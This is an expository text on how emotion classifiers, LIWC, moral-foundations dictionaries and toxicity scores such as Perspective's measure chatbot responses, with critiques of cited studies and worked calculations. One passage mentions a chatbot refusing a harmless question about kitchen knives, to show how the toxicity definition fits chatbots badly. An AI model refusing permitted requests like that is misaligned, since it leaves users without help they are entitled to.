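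Readers found a fair amount of joy in the unsteered texts, but the classifier's joy score was close to zero. This is worrying for research on chatbots, because the unsteered texts are the closest to what a chatbot normally writes. At full steering strength, the classifier's scores for disgust, fear and joy came close to the maximum of 1, but the readers' average ratings never exceeded 5 out of 7. The classifier's scores could therefore fail to show differences between strongly emotional texts that readers still notice.

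Competing labels affected the classifier's anger scores. As steering towards anger increased, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score for the same texts rose from 0.2 to above 0.5. Readers also found disgust in these texts, along with some sadness, but they gave higher ratings for anger as well. A study that used only the classifier's anger score would have missed most of the change.

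The readers often disagreed with one another. The last column of the table gives the intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if individual readers' ratings agreed perfectly. A classifier that disagrees with a single reader may therefore be no worse than a second reader. Averages over ten readers were much more reliable, at 0.71 to 0.87 for every emotion except surprise (0.28). The advice to label more texts rather than use more coders makes sense for estimating an average or training a classifier, but checking the scores of individual responses requires several readers for each one.

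The experiment may also have been unusually easy for the classifier. Since the steering was based on Reddit comments labeled for emotion, it probably made the model write more like the human posts used to train such classifiers.

*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* asked six models to write tweets that conveyed one of ten emotions without naming it or using a direct synonym. A classifier trained on human posts had an F1 score of 0.77 on other human posts but only 0.18 on the models' tweets. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and random guessing among ten equally common emotions would score about 0.10. A classifier trained on the models' tweets scored 0.77 on other tweets by models but only 0.21 on human posts.

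The study used the emotion in each prompt as the tweet's "correct" label and reports no check of whether readers thought the tweet conveyed it, so the results don't establish that emotion classifiers fail on model text. The ban on naming the emotion also removed words that a classifier could have relied on in human posts. The success of the classifier trained on model text shows that the tweets for different emotions differed consistently, but they could have differed in topic as well as tone. Readers' labels for a few hundred of the tweets would help to separate these explanations.

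### LIWC scores for model text

Researchers have also used LIWC to compare human and model text, usually without asking anyone how the texts sound. Sandler, Choung and colleagues (2024), in *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations*, had two copies of GPT-3.5 talk to each other about emotional situations taken from 19,533 conversations between crowdworkers. The ChatGPT dialogues averaged 65.66 on LIWC's Tone, higher than the human average of 54.37. But ChatGPT and people used almost the same percentage of positive emotion words (2.40% and 2.36%) and negative emotion words (1.45% and 1.49%), and neither difference was significant.

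This is possible because Tone uses a broader list, which includes words associated with emotion, such as "birth" and "death". ChatGPT may have used more pleasant words without naming more emotions. Length could also explain part of the difference, since the ChatGPT dialogues averaged 300 words and the human ones 58. Sandler and colleagues argue that length doesn't matter because LIWC reports percentages. They are right about the average percentage of emotion words, but Tone is a percentile on a curved scale, so the extra noise in short texts changes its average.

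On the invented Tone scale from the previous section, length alone can change the average score. Suppose that positive words exceed negative ones by an average of 3 percentage points in both sets of dialogues, that 6% of words count towards Tone, and that each word is drawn independently. The difference between positive and negative words would then have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points in a 58-word text and 1.4 points in a 300-word text, and the average Tone would be about 60 for the short texts and 66 for the long ones. Cutting the long dialogues to 58 words before scoring them would show how much of the real difference is due to length.

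GPT-3.5 also scored lower than people on Authentic, 52.49 against 63.99. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, published in March 2026, models often scored above 90. The paper also studied Arabic, but used LIWC only on English text. The higher scores don't show that models became more sincere, because the first study scored conversations and the second scored tweets. The 2026 paper calls the models' scores inflated and the human ones more moderate. But human posts about anger, sadness, joy, fear and surprise scored between 98 and 99, as high as the models' tweets or higher. The human scores were much lower only for disgust, irony, sarcasm and anticipation.

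Human posts about anger had a Tone score of 1, while GPT-4o's angry tweets scored 93. The paper interprets this as a failure to express emotion realistically, but the dictionary could equally have scored the tweets wrongly. "Fantastic, another wonderful Monday of meetings that could have been emails" sounds annoyed to most readers, but its only obvious emotional words are positive. A model that has to convey anger without naming it might well write many sentences like this.

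Even the basic scores can be hard to interpret. *Making Sense of “Cozy Chaos”*, by Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, compares 24 models with 24 students on tasks such as inventing words and completing phrases. It reports average LIWC Tone scores of 2,287 for the models and 1,169 for the students, although Tone can't exceed 99. The figures appear to be sums, and if each is the total for one participant's 48 responses, the averages per response are about 48 and 24. On LIWC's usual interpretation, both are on the negative side, which is odd for models whose language the paper describes as positive. The paper concludes that the models lack "emotional and experiential depth", and leaves human evaluation to future work.

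None of these three LIWC studies collected readers' ratings of tone. Diallo and colleagues did collect ratings, but they studied a 2024 model and used a classifier rather than a dictionary. We can't tell from their results whether either kind of tool matches readers' impressions of individual responses from 2026 chatbots.

### From words to the writer

Some researchers use word counts to draw conclusions about the writer as well as the text. Sandler and colleagues, for example, write that ChatGPT showed empathy and interest in others through its use of pronouns. Their evidence was ChatGPT's high score on Clout, which they interpret as a measure of attention to others.

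Psychologists link word use to traits by collecting texts from people whose traits they have measured separately. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) used several such collections, including 2,348 essays by people who had filled in a personality questionnaire. They calculated the share of each essay's words that fell in a dictionary category and correlated that share with the writers' traits.

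The links between personality and emotion words are real but weak, so word counts are a poor guide to any single author, even a human one. In the same essays, the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.19, which means that differences in neuroticism account for less than 4% of the variation in how often people use such words. For extraversion and positive emotion words, the correlation was about 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

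These links are also hard to apply to a language model because the correlations describe differences between people. They probably arise because a trait such as a tendency to worry affects both how people write and how they answer a questionnaire. A model's words depend on its training and its prompt. If a user asks for a diary entry by an anxious student, the share of negative words will rise, but that is not evidence of a lasting trait in the model.

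If researchers gave many models a personality questionnaire and correlated the answers with the models' word use, a correlation might only show that each model has a consistent style, because the answers are also text that the models learned to produce. That style could be worth knowing about, and researchers can describe it without attributing feelings or a personality to the model.

The links can also weaken when a model revises a person's writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 polish or rephrase human texts. They trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from the original texts, then applied them to the revised versions. The F1 scores fell by 5 to 9 points, depending on the trait. Drops of this size matter because the classifiers weren't much better than chance to begin with.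 For personality, F1 fell from 0.658 to 0.602, against a random baseline of 0.514, so the classifiers lost about two fifths of their advantage over guessing. For age group, they lost about 85% of it.

The errors also went in consistent directions. After the revision, the classifiers more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and younger authors for older ones, and they underestimated most aspects of empathy.

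Some links between particular words and traits also weakened. In the original texts, women used more negative emotion words than men, by a quarter of a standard deviation. After revision, the difference was 0.09 standard deviations and no longer significant. But some of the links that Sourati and colleagues count as weakened barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose significance at the usual threshold. The link between neuroticism and negative emotion words did not weaken (0.190 before revision and 0.199 after).

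Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues had described the losses more cautiously, since most of their classifiers showed no significant decline when tested separately. Both studies asked only for neutral edits and used models that are now old. Someone who asks a chatbot to make an angry email sound friendlier wants it to change the emotional words, so a count of those words would mostly reflect the request.

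## Can a moral-foundations measure show which values a response expresses?

Researchers also score text for moral values, mostly with tools built on moral foundations theory. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed this theory, which holds that moral judgments draw on five main concerns, or foundations. Care is concern for people who suffer or need protection. Fairness covers justice, rights and cheating. Loyalty means standing by one's group, and authority means respect for legitimate leaders and traditions. Purity, also called sanctity, means avoiding contamination of the body or character. Each foundation has a virtue side and a vice side, such as care and harm. In the United States, liberals tend to rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give the five more equal weight. Some psychologists add liberty as a sixth foundation, and others think all moral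 judgment is based on perceived harm.

### Word lists, axes and classifiers

Graham, Haidt and Nosek published the first Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) in 2009. They listed typical words for each virtue and vice, added synonyms and antonyms, and removed words that didn't fit (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2021, *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*). "Compassion" counts towards care, and "injustice" towards the vice side of fairness. The list has only 324 word stems, so it misses a lot of moral language. In 2019, Frimer and colleagues published MFD 2.0, which has 2,014 words. They expanded the list using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors.

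Both lists record only whether a word belongs to a category. In 2021, Hopp and colleagues published the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), which uses probabilities instead. They asked a crowd of annotators to highlight the moral content of news articles. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*, the resulting list has 3,270 words, each with the probability that annotators highlighted it for each foundation.

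FrameAxis, a method from 2020, can also score words that are on no list. It starts with a set of virtue words and a set of vice words for one foundation and subtracts the average vector of the vice words from that of the virtue words. The difference, A, is an axis that runs from vice to virtue. The method then calculates the cosine similarity s(w) between each word w in a text and the axis:

s(w) = (A · w) / (|A| |w|)

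This is positive for words that point towards the virtue and negative for words that point towards the vice. The intensity of the foundation in the text is

I = Σ f(w) (s(w) − B)² / Σ f(w)

where f(w) is how often the word occurs and B is a baseline value for that foundation.

Suppose a user asks whether to report a friend who has been taking money from the till at work. The chatbot responds, "Being loyal to a friend is understandable, but staying silent wouldn't be fair to the others." Most readers would say this response puts fairness above loyalty. If "loyal" and "fair" are its only words in the MFD, the two foundations tie at one point each.

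The eMFD also has scores for many ordinary words. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loyal" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| "friend" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "fair" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Share of total | 15% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 7.5% |

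Loyalty now comes first, although the chatbot advises against it, and purity gets 7.5% in a response that has nothing to do with purity.

For FrameAxis, suppose "fair" has a similarity of 0.40 to the fairness axis and the baseline is 0.05. The word then adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to the numerator. If each of the other 15 words is 0.10 away from the baseline, together they add 0.15. More than half of the fairness intensity would then come from words like "staying" and "understandable". Squaring also removes the direction. A word at −0.30, on the vice side, would add as much as "fair" does, so a high intensity could come from either praise for fairness or talk of cheating.

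A trained classifier can take word order into account, so it could in principle learn what "wouldn't be fair" means. Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *MFTCXplain*, list four collections of tweets, Reddit comments and Facebook posts on which such classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.82. But the usual labels record which moral concerns a text contains, so even a perfect classifier would probably label the till response with both loyalty and fairness, which wouldn't show which one the response put first.

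None of those four collections contains chatbot responses, and moral classifiers may not transfer well to new domains. *What does a text classifier learn about morality?* (2023) presents a method for comparing the moral rhetoric that classifiers learn in different domains. It warns that a classifier with better overall performance in a new domain can still make critical mistakes there, especially on texts about minority groups.

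### What moral words reveal about people

People can agree fairly well on which foundations a text mentions. Trager and colleagues had two annotators label each of about 1,000 Portuguese tweets. Cohen's kappa was above 0.60 for every category and above 0.80 for four of them, including loyalty. These figures are somewhat inflated because the annotators had discussed their disagreements and the tweets were all about one political event, the resignation of Brazil's justice minister.

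The evidence for the dictionaries is more mixed. As the theory predicts, Breitbart, a right-wing news site, scored higher on the eMFD for loyalty and authority language, and the left-wing Huffington Post scored higher for care and fairness language. This is encouraging, though the two sites also cover different stories. The eMFD was also better than the earlier lists at predicting how often people shared articles on Facebook, so the choice of dictionary can change a study's results. Graham and colleagues used the original MFD to show that liberal and conservative sermons differ in their moral language, but Kennedy and colleagues note that a later series of studies only partly replicated this.

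Kennedy and colleagues also tested whether moral words reveal a writer's own values. They collected 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much each foundation matters to them, and tried to predict their answers from the posts. The table shows the percentage of the variation between people that several methods explained. BERT is a neural network that represents words in context.

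| Method | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFD word counts | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| MFD 2.0 word counts | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| LIWC word counts | 4.0 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 8.8 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 20.9 |

Counts of moral words did best for purity, where they explained 10% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.32. For fairness, the same dictionary explained 0.6%, a correlation of about 0.08, so counting someone's fairness words is almost no help in predicting how much they value fairness. The fairness questions were the least reliable part of the questionnaire, with an internal consistency of 0.64 against 0.87 for purity. This accounts for little of the gap, since correcting for it would raise the figures to only about 0.9% for fairness and 11.5% for purity.

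General vocabulary predicted people's values better than explicitly moral words did. For authority, LIWC explained almost three times as much as MFD 2.0. Perhaps people who value authority write about different parts of life, and those topics predict that value better than words like "obey" do.

Virtue and vice words can also relate to different moral concerns. In *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020) studied 2,688 people and found that those who used more virtue words placed more importance on care and purity, whereas those who used more vice words placed less importance on authority. A score that adds virtue and vice words together would hide this difference.

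These results come from people who wrote 1,158 words on average. A single chatbot response is usually much shorter, and as with personality, the links may not hold for language models.

### Liberal and conservative prompts

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) was an early study of moral words in model text. Simmons asked models to explain, as a liberal or as a conservative, why each of 3,000 described situations and actions was moral or immoral. This gave 12,000 prompts for each of four models: three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families, and Meta's OPT-30B. The responses were at most about 50 words long.

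Simmons scored the responses with the MFD, MFD 2.0 and eMFD. He combined each foundation's virtue and vice words, then divided its score by the total for all five foundations. He measured the effect of political identity as a foundation's share in the liberal response minus its share in the conservative one. Moral foundations theory predicts positive differences for care and fairness and negative ones for the other three. The differences had the predicted sign in 49 of the 60 combinations of model, dictionary and foundation. The other 11 differences were each smaller than one percentage point.

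The 60 results are far from independent, so they are weaker evidence of agreement between the three dictionaries than they seem. All three dictionaries scored the same responses, and their word lists overlap. The five shares also have to add up to 100%, so a rise in one means a fall elsewhere. Suppose a liberal response contains two care words and two fairness words, and the conservative response contains the same four plus one authority word. Care and fairness each have a 50% share in the liberal response and a 40% share in the conservative one, so the liberal response appears to emphasize both more, although it has no more words for either.

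Shares are also unstable in such short texts. If a response contains no listed words, the formula divides zero by zero. A response with a single listed word would get 100% for one foundation.

Still, a shift this consistent is unlikely to be noise. It shows that the models changed their moral vocabulary to suit the political label in the prompt. The same model produced both the "liberal" and the "conservative" pattern, so neither can be read as its own values. Simmons doesn't read them that way either; he calls the behaviour mimicry and says he doesn't attribute communicative intent to the models.

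The models he tested are long out of date, but later work has also found that a prompt can assign moral views. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that prompts could make a model emphasise a chosen foundation in its questionnaire answers. But assigned views may not be stable. *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly gave the same moral questionnaire to open models with assigned political personas and got inconsistent answers.

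### Care words without care values

Ordinary wording can influence a moral-foundations score, as a political label more obviously can. If a user asks, "Would it be disloyal to change jobs?", one chatbot might repeat the question before answering, while another might just write, "No, go ahead." The first gets a higher loyalty score because it repeats the word "disloyal", even if the advice is identical.

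A response's topic also affects its score. A response about choosing a care home may use the word "care" ten times without making any moral judgment. In a separate experiment with a GPT-3.5 model, Simmons found that, for each of the five foundations, the model used more of that foundation's words when a scenario clearly involved it. This sensitivity to topic is desirable in a measure of what a response is about, but not in a measure of the model's values.

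Responses that deny a value's relevance are harder to score. "Compassion has nothing to do with it, because he signed the contract" rejects an appeal to care but contains a care word. The problem gets worse when a study counts harm words towards care. Trager and colleagues keep virtues and vices apart because a tweet that condemns harm doesn't necessarily express care. Annotators labelled one of their examples, a hostile tweet telling supporters of gun control to hurt themselves, as "harm". A measure that merged harm with care would count that tweet as evidence of concern for care.

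Moral words in a response, like emotion words, may come from a text the model is quoting or editing. For example, a summary of a politician's speech about betrayal and the homeland will score high on loyalty. Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, studied how 12 models alter the moral content of texts they rewrite. In such a task, the rewritten text's score mostly reflects the original author, so the difference between the two texts' scores is more informative.

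Word lists can just as easily miss a value that a response expresses. "I'd stay with her until the ambulance comes" clearly expresses care, but it may not contain any word from the lists.

Even for people, moral language depends on circumstances. Dolan (2021) reports in *Members of Congress with less political power make greater use of moral language* that Wang and Inbar analysed 687,360 tweets by members of the US Congress and found that politicians tend to moralise more when they have less power. Democrats, for example, used more moral language after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. A change in their situation is a much more plausible explanation than a sudden strengthening of their values.

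Even with identical prompts, models can differ in how often they restate the question, quote other people or mention a value only to reject it.

### Comparing words with ratings

A defender of these measures could reply that their results can be checked against a model's moral judgments. If a model that writes more about care also judges cruelty more harshly, the two results support each other. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) makes this kind of comparison for 21 models from six companies, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

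Kirgis used 116 one-sentence scenarios that psychologists had tested on a representative sample of Americans. Most describe a violation of one moral foundation, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Each model rated how wrong the behaviour was, from 0 to 4, and could add a comment explaining the rating. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. For most companies, the more capable models were further from the human average.

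Kirgis then applied FrameAxis to the one-sentence explanations, using virtue and vice words from the eMFD. xAI's models, whose ratings were relatively close to the human average, used less care and fairness language than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kirgis sees "striking similarities" between these scores and the pattern in the ratings, and concludes that the models rely on different foundations.

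Every model responded to the same scenarios, so differences in topic can't explain the result. But Kirgis only compares two charts by eye and gives no correlation. With averages for only six companies, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. FrameAxis intensity also ignores direction, so "this is cruel" and "this isn't cruel" could get the same care score while accompanying opposite ratings.

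A more basic weakness is that the rating and the explanation came from the same reply, with the rating first. A model that has just written "4" will naturally go on to describe something terrible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings and explanations would agree 90% of the time for a model with stable moral priorities, and 80% of the time for a model without them that writes explanations to fit its ratings. If we began by thinking the two equally likely, seeing agreement would raise the probability of stable priorities from 50% to only 53%. Agreement is weak evidence because we'd expect to see it either way. Collecting the explanations in separate conversations, without a rating, would be a better test.

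The ratings may also be a poor guide to what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. When they reversed the order of the answer options, between 28% and 60% of a model's answers changed. They also asked the models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell colleagues about an event the boss had excluded them from. For every foundation, the correlation between a model's questionnaire score and its advice was either weakly positive or negative.

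This result is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the models gave rather similar advice. For example, they sided with authority in 23% to 34% of the relevant dilemmas. With so little variation, even a good questionnaire might not rank the models correctly. GPT-4o also classified which side the advice had taken, and its classifications matched human judgments in 88% of the cases the researchers checked. Still, the study found no evidence that the moral ratings predict anything, and such evidence is needed before using them to validate moral word counts.

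The names of the foundations can also mislead. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, models prompted to prioritise the care foundation gave 39% less in a donation task than models prompted to prioritise loyalty. The prompt influenced behaviour, but in a direction few people would have guessed from the word "care".

A model's choices between competing values would be more informative than its vocabulary. In the case of the till, a researcher could vary the wording, the sum of money and the closeness of the friendship, and record whether the model recommends reporting the theft. If it consistently did so across hundreds of such dilemmas, we could say that its advice tends to favour fairness over loyalty, however it is phrased.

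In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activations of 14 open models. For each foundation, they calculated a direction in a model's activations, much as Diallo and colleagues did for emotions. Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation tended to line up with the matching direction. Steering a model along one of these directions shifted its moral judgments in predictable ways.

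This is better evidence than a word count that the foundations play a part in how these models reach moral judgments. But a model needs some representation of authority to recognise that a child in a story is disobedient, whether or not it judges disobedience to be wrong. The steering experiments show that strengthening a direction changes the model's judgments, but they don't measure how much weight the model gives to that foundation without steering.

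## What does a toxicity classifier's number mean?

A toxicity classifier returns a number between 0 and 1. Perspective's score is an estimate of how likely a reader is to call the text toxic, so 0.9 does not mean "extremely toxic". The score can be read as this probability only in a collection where about half of the texts are toxic. Most chatbot responses are harmless, so the true probability is usually far below the score.

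### From raters to a score

Suppose someone comments on a news article, "That's a ridiculous idea and you should be embarrassed." Jigsaw paid crowdworkers to rate comments like this one, including some from discussions between Wikipedia editors. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. Rieder and Skop (2021) reconstructed this process from interviews, documentation and code in *The fabrics of machine moderation*.

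For its early models, Jigsaw combined each comment's ratings into a single label, toxic or not toxic. It later published fractional labels for about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a course notebook that reproduces the data's description, explains that up to ten people rated most comments as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". A comment's label is the share of its ratings that are "very toxic" or "toxic". For example, a comment is labelled 0.6 if one rater finds it very toxic, five find it toxic, one can't say and three find it not toxic.

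A neural network then learns to predict the labels. Early versions of Perspective represented a comment by the words it contained, and later ones used word embeddings. By 2022, Jigsaw had moved to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and Hartmann and colleagues put its training data at 38 million records. During training, the network outputs a number p for each comment, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce a loss. For a label y, the usual loss is

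L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

If 60% of raters objected to a text and its label is 0.6, the training loss is smallest when the classifier outputs 0.6. If researchers round that label up to 1 because most raters objected, the loss is smallest when the output is 1. A classifier trained on fractions therefore learns to predict what share of readers would object to a text, while one trained on rounded labels learns to predict how likely it is that most of them would. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used fractions to train their own classifier on the Civil Comments data.

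According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 words, and Jigsaw's published documentation doesn't mention this limit. If a chatbot writes 400 words and becomes rude near the end, the score won't reflect the rudeness unless the researcher splits the response into shorter pieces.

### What counts as toxic

Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign. Jigsaw also cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. The definition mentions leaving because the developers were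 worried that abuse silences people.

Hartmann and colleagues object that toxic comments don't reliably make people leave. They cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced how long they spent there and how much content they viewed. Other research found that toxic conversations on Twitter tend to attract more replies than non-toxic ones. Harassment can still silence its targets while entertaining onlookers, so these findings don't refute Jigsaw's original concern. But they show that a comment's effect depends on the reader, which makes it odd to define toxicity by a single effect and then score the text alone.

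The definition also fits chatbots poorly. A chatbot's response usually has only one reader, who may end the conversation for many reasons. If a chatbot answers a harmless question about kitchen knives with "I can't help with that", the response is arguably unreasonable and quite likely to make the user leave. It would then meet the definition, though few people would call it toxic.

Another criticism is that the raters didn't work from the published definition, which counts a comment as toxic only if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave. Rieder and Skop quote the instructions to the crowdworkers, which describe a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". Under these instructions, a comment could be rated toxic if it met only one of the two conditions, such as an insult between friends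 that drives nobody away, or a long, polite lecture that makes people leave. The word "otherwise" suggests that whoever wrote the instructions assumed that rude comments make people leave.

Jigsaw's descriptions vary on this point. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, also uses "or". It says the toxicity score is based on a text's similarity to comments that people have called toxic or likely to make them leave. But under the rating scale for the Civil Comments data, as *Conversations Toxicity Detection* reproduces it, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". The criticism therefore applies to the instructions that Rieder and Skop describe, but not to Jigsaw's largest public dataset.

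Perspective also scores attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for giving each only a one-sentence definition and not explaining how the attributes differ or how they relate to toxicity as a whole. The attributes can overlap a lot. In the instructions that Welbl and colleagues adapted from Perspective's, an insult is inflammatory, insulting or negative language towards a person or a group, and "identity based negativity" includes negative language against, for example, a religious group. Almost any hostile remark about a religious group would count as both, so researchers shouldn't treat a model's high scores on the two attributes as independent findings.

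Because the definition is so vague, researchers can easily use the score to measure something other than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human codes for political incivility. F1 was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold the researchers used. This is poor agreement, but it may partly reflect a difference between toxicity and incivility, since a politician can undermine an opponent's legitimacy in polite language.

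### Likelihood is not severity

Jigsaw's archived Perspective page explains the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. In an example from Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Welbl and colleagues likewise warn that a text with a score of 0.7 isn't necessarily more severe than one with 0.5.

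In an invented example, a classifier might score a chatbot's message "You're being a bit of an idiot" at 0.85, because most people would call it rude, though only mildly so. It might score "I know which school your daughter goes to" at 0.15, because the message contains no rude words and is harmless in many contexts. As a threat, it would be much worse than the insult. In practice, the likelihood that people will call a message toxic often rises with its severity, since nearly everyone recognises vicious abuse as toxic. But the score can't be used to tell a mild insult from vicious abuse when everyone notices both.

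Perspective's "severe toxicity" attribute doesn't fully solve this problem. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw derived it from the same ratings to detect comments that people would call "very toxic". Its score is therefore the likelihood that people would make that stronger judgment, and still doesn't measure how bad a text is.

Researchers often forget this when they average scores. For example, RealToxicityPrompts has a measure called Expected Maximum Toxicity. A model continues each prompt 25 times, and researchers take the highest Perspective score for each prompt and average these scores. If a change in training reduces the average from 0.6 to 0.3, the classifier gives the highest-scoring outputs a lower probability of being toxic. The outputs that are toxic could be just as vicious as before, even though the measure's name suggests that the model's worst outputs have become half as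 toxic.

Even when read as a likelihood, a score of 0.6 can reflect disagreement among readers or uncertainty in the classifier, and the score alone doesn't show which. If 100 responses all score 0.6, each one might offend 60% of readers. Or 60 of them might offend everyone and the other 40 nobody, with the classifier unable to distinguish the two groups. The score is equally correct in both cases, because a random reader has a 60% chance of objecting to a random response. But most readers would object to each of the 100 responses in the first case, and to only 60 of them in the second.

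### Calibrated, but for which texts?

Welbl and colleagues call Perspective's scores calibrated, whereas Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated. Both could be right, because a classifier can be calibrated on one collection of texts but not on another.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, report that Jigsaw did calibrate the scores, using isotonic regression, which converts raw scores into probabilities with a step function that never goes down. Jigsaw didn't publish the full details, but Vidgen and colleagues understood that the main purpose was to keep 0.8 a useful cutoff whenever Jigsaw updated the model. A score of 0.9 may well have meant a 90% chance of toxicity in the half-toxic collection mentioned earlier, which Hartmann and colleagues found described in a 2017 technical note from Jigsaw. They are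 right that it doesn't mean this in ordinary text, where toxicity is much rarer. *Model Quality*, a page from Jigsaw's Conversation AI project, gives an example in which 1 in 100 comments is toxic and notes that most communities are thought to have even fewer.

We can work out how much this matters. In a half-toxic collection, a score of 0.9 means that texts with that score are toxic nine times as often as not. Since the collection has equal numbers of both kinds, a toxic text must be nine times as likely as a non-toxic one to get this score. Now suppose that only 1% of texts are toxic, but that toxic and non-toxic texts are otherwise the same as before. There are 99 non-toxic texts for every toxic one, so the odds that a text scored 0.9 is toxic are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. That is a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. In general, if a score s is correct at 50% prevalence, the probability at prevalence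 π is

P = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

| Score | 50% of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

When 1% of texts are toxic, even a score of 0.99 gives only an even chance.

The assumption that the texts are otherwise the same is strong. Perspective was trained on comments written by people, and harmless chatbot responses may get high scores more often than harmless comments do, for example when a refusal repeats an insult. If harmless responses got a score of 0.9 twice as often as harmless comments, the probability at 1% prevalence would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%.

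Vidgen and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human labels on real tweets. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, and drew 50 from each twentieth of Perspective's scale, 1,000 in total. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet, and the study used the majority label. Among tweets with a score of about 0.7, the probability of toxicity was only about 0.2. Sampling equally across the scale doesn't bias this result, because it concerns the share of toxic tweets at a given score.

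From the formula above, we would expect this result if about 10% of the tweets were toxic. But prevalence may not be the only reason for the gap. The annotators had only Perspective's public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, so they may have labeled fewer tweets toxic than Jigsaw's crowdworkers would have. They also differed widely, with one finding 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another finding 103. Even so, each annotator's labels implied probabilities well below Perspective's scores.

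A badly calibrated classifier can still be good at ranking texts. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Perspective's AUC on these tweets was 0.899, where 0.5 is chance. The scores put the tweets in roughly the right order but were much too high as probabilities. Vidgen and colleagues used 80% of the labelled tweets to convert the scores into better probabilities, and tested the conversion on the rest. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual label, fell from 0.25 to 0.06.

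Newer models have calibration problems too. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) studied language models that classify texts, including for toxicity, after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. They write that modern language models tend to be overconfident, so substantially fewer than 90% of the predictions made with more than 90% confidence may be correct. Replacing Perspective with a more capable model may therefore improve the ranking without giving trustworthy probabilities.

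### Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation endpoint

Detoxify, from Unitary, is the most popular open alternative to Perspective. Unitary trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. According to Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, the "original" model is BERT trained on data from the first competition. Later models use data from the other two, including Civil Comments. Detoxify's scores therefore reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and its raters' judgments.

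The same score can mean different things in two classifiers. A network that isn't adjusted after training is calibrated, at best, to the mix of texts it learned from. If one classifier's scores are correct for a collection that is 10% toxic, and another's for a collection that is 50% toxic, a text that scores 0.7 on the first should score about 0.95 on the second, even if both have learned the same things. A study that switches from the first to the second but keeps a threshold of 0.7 will count many more texts as toxic.

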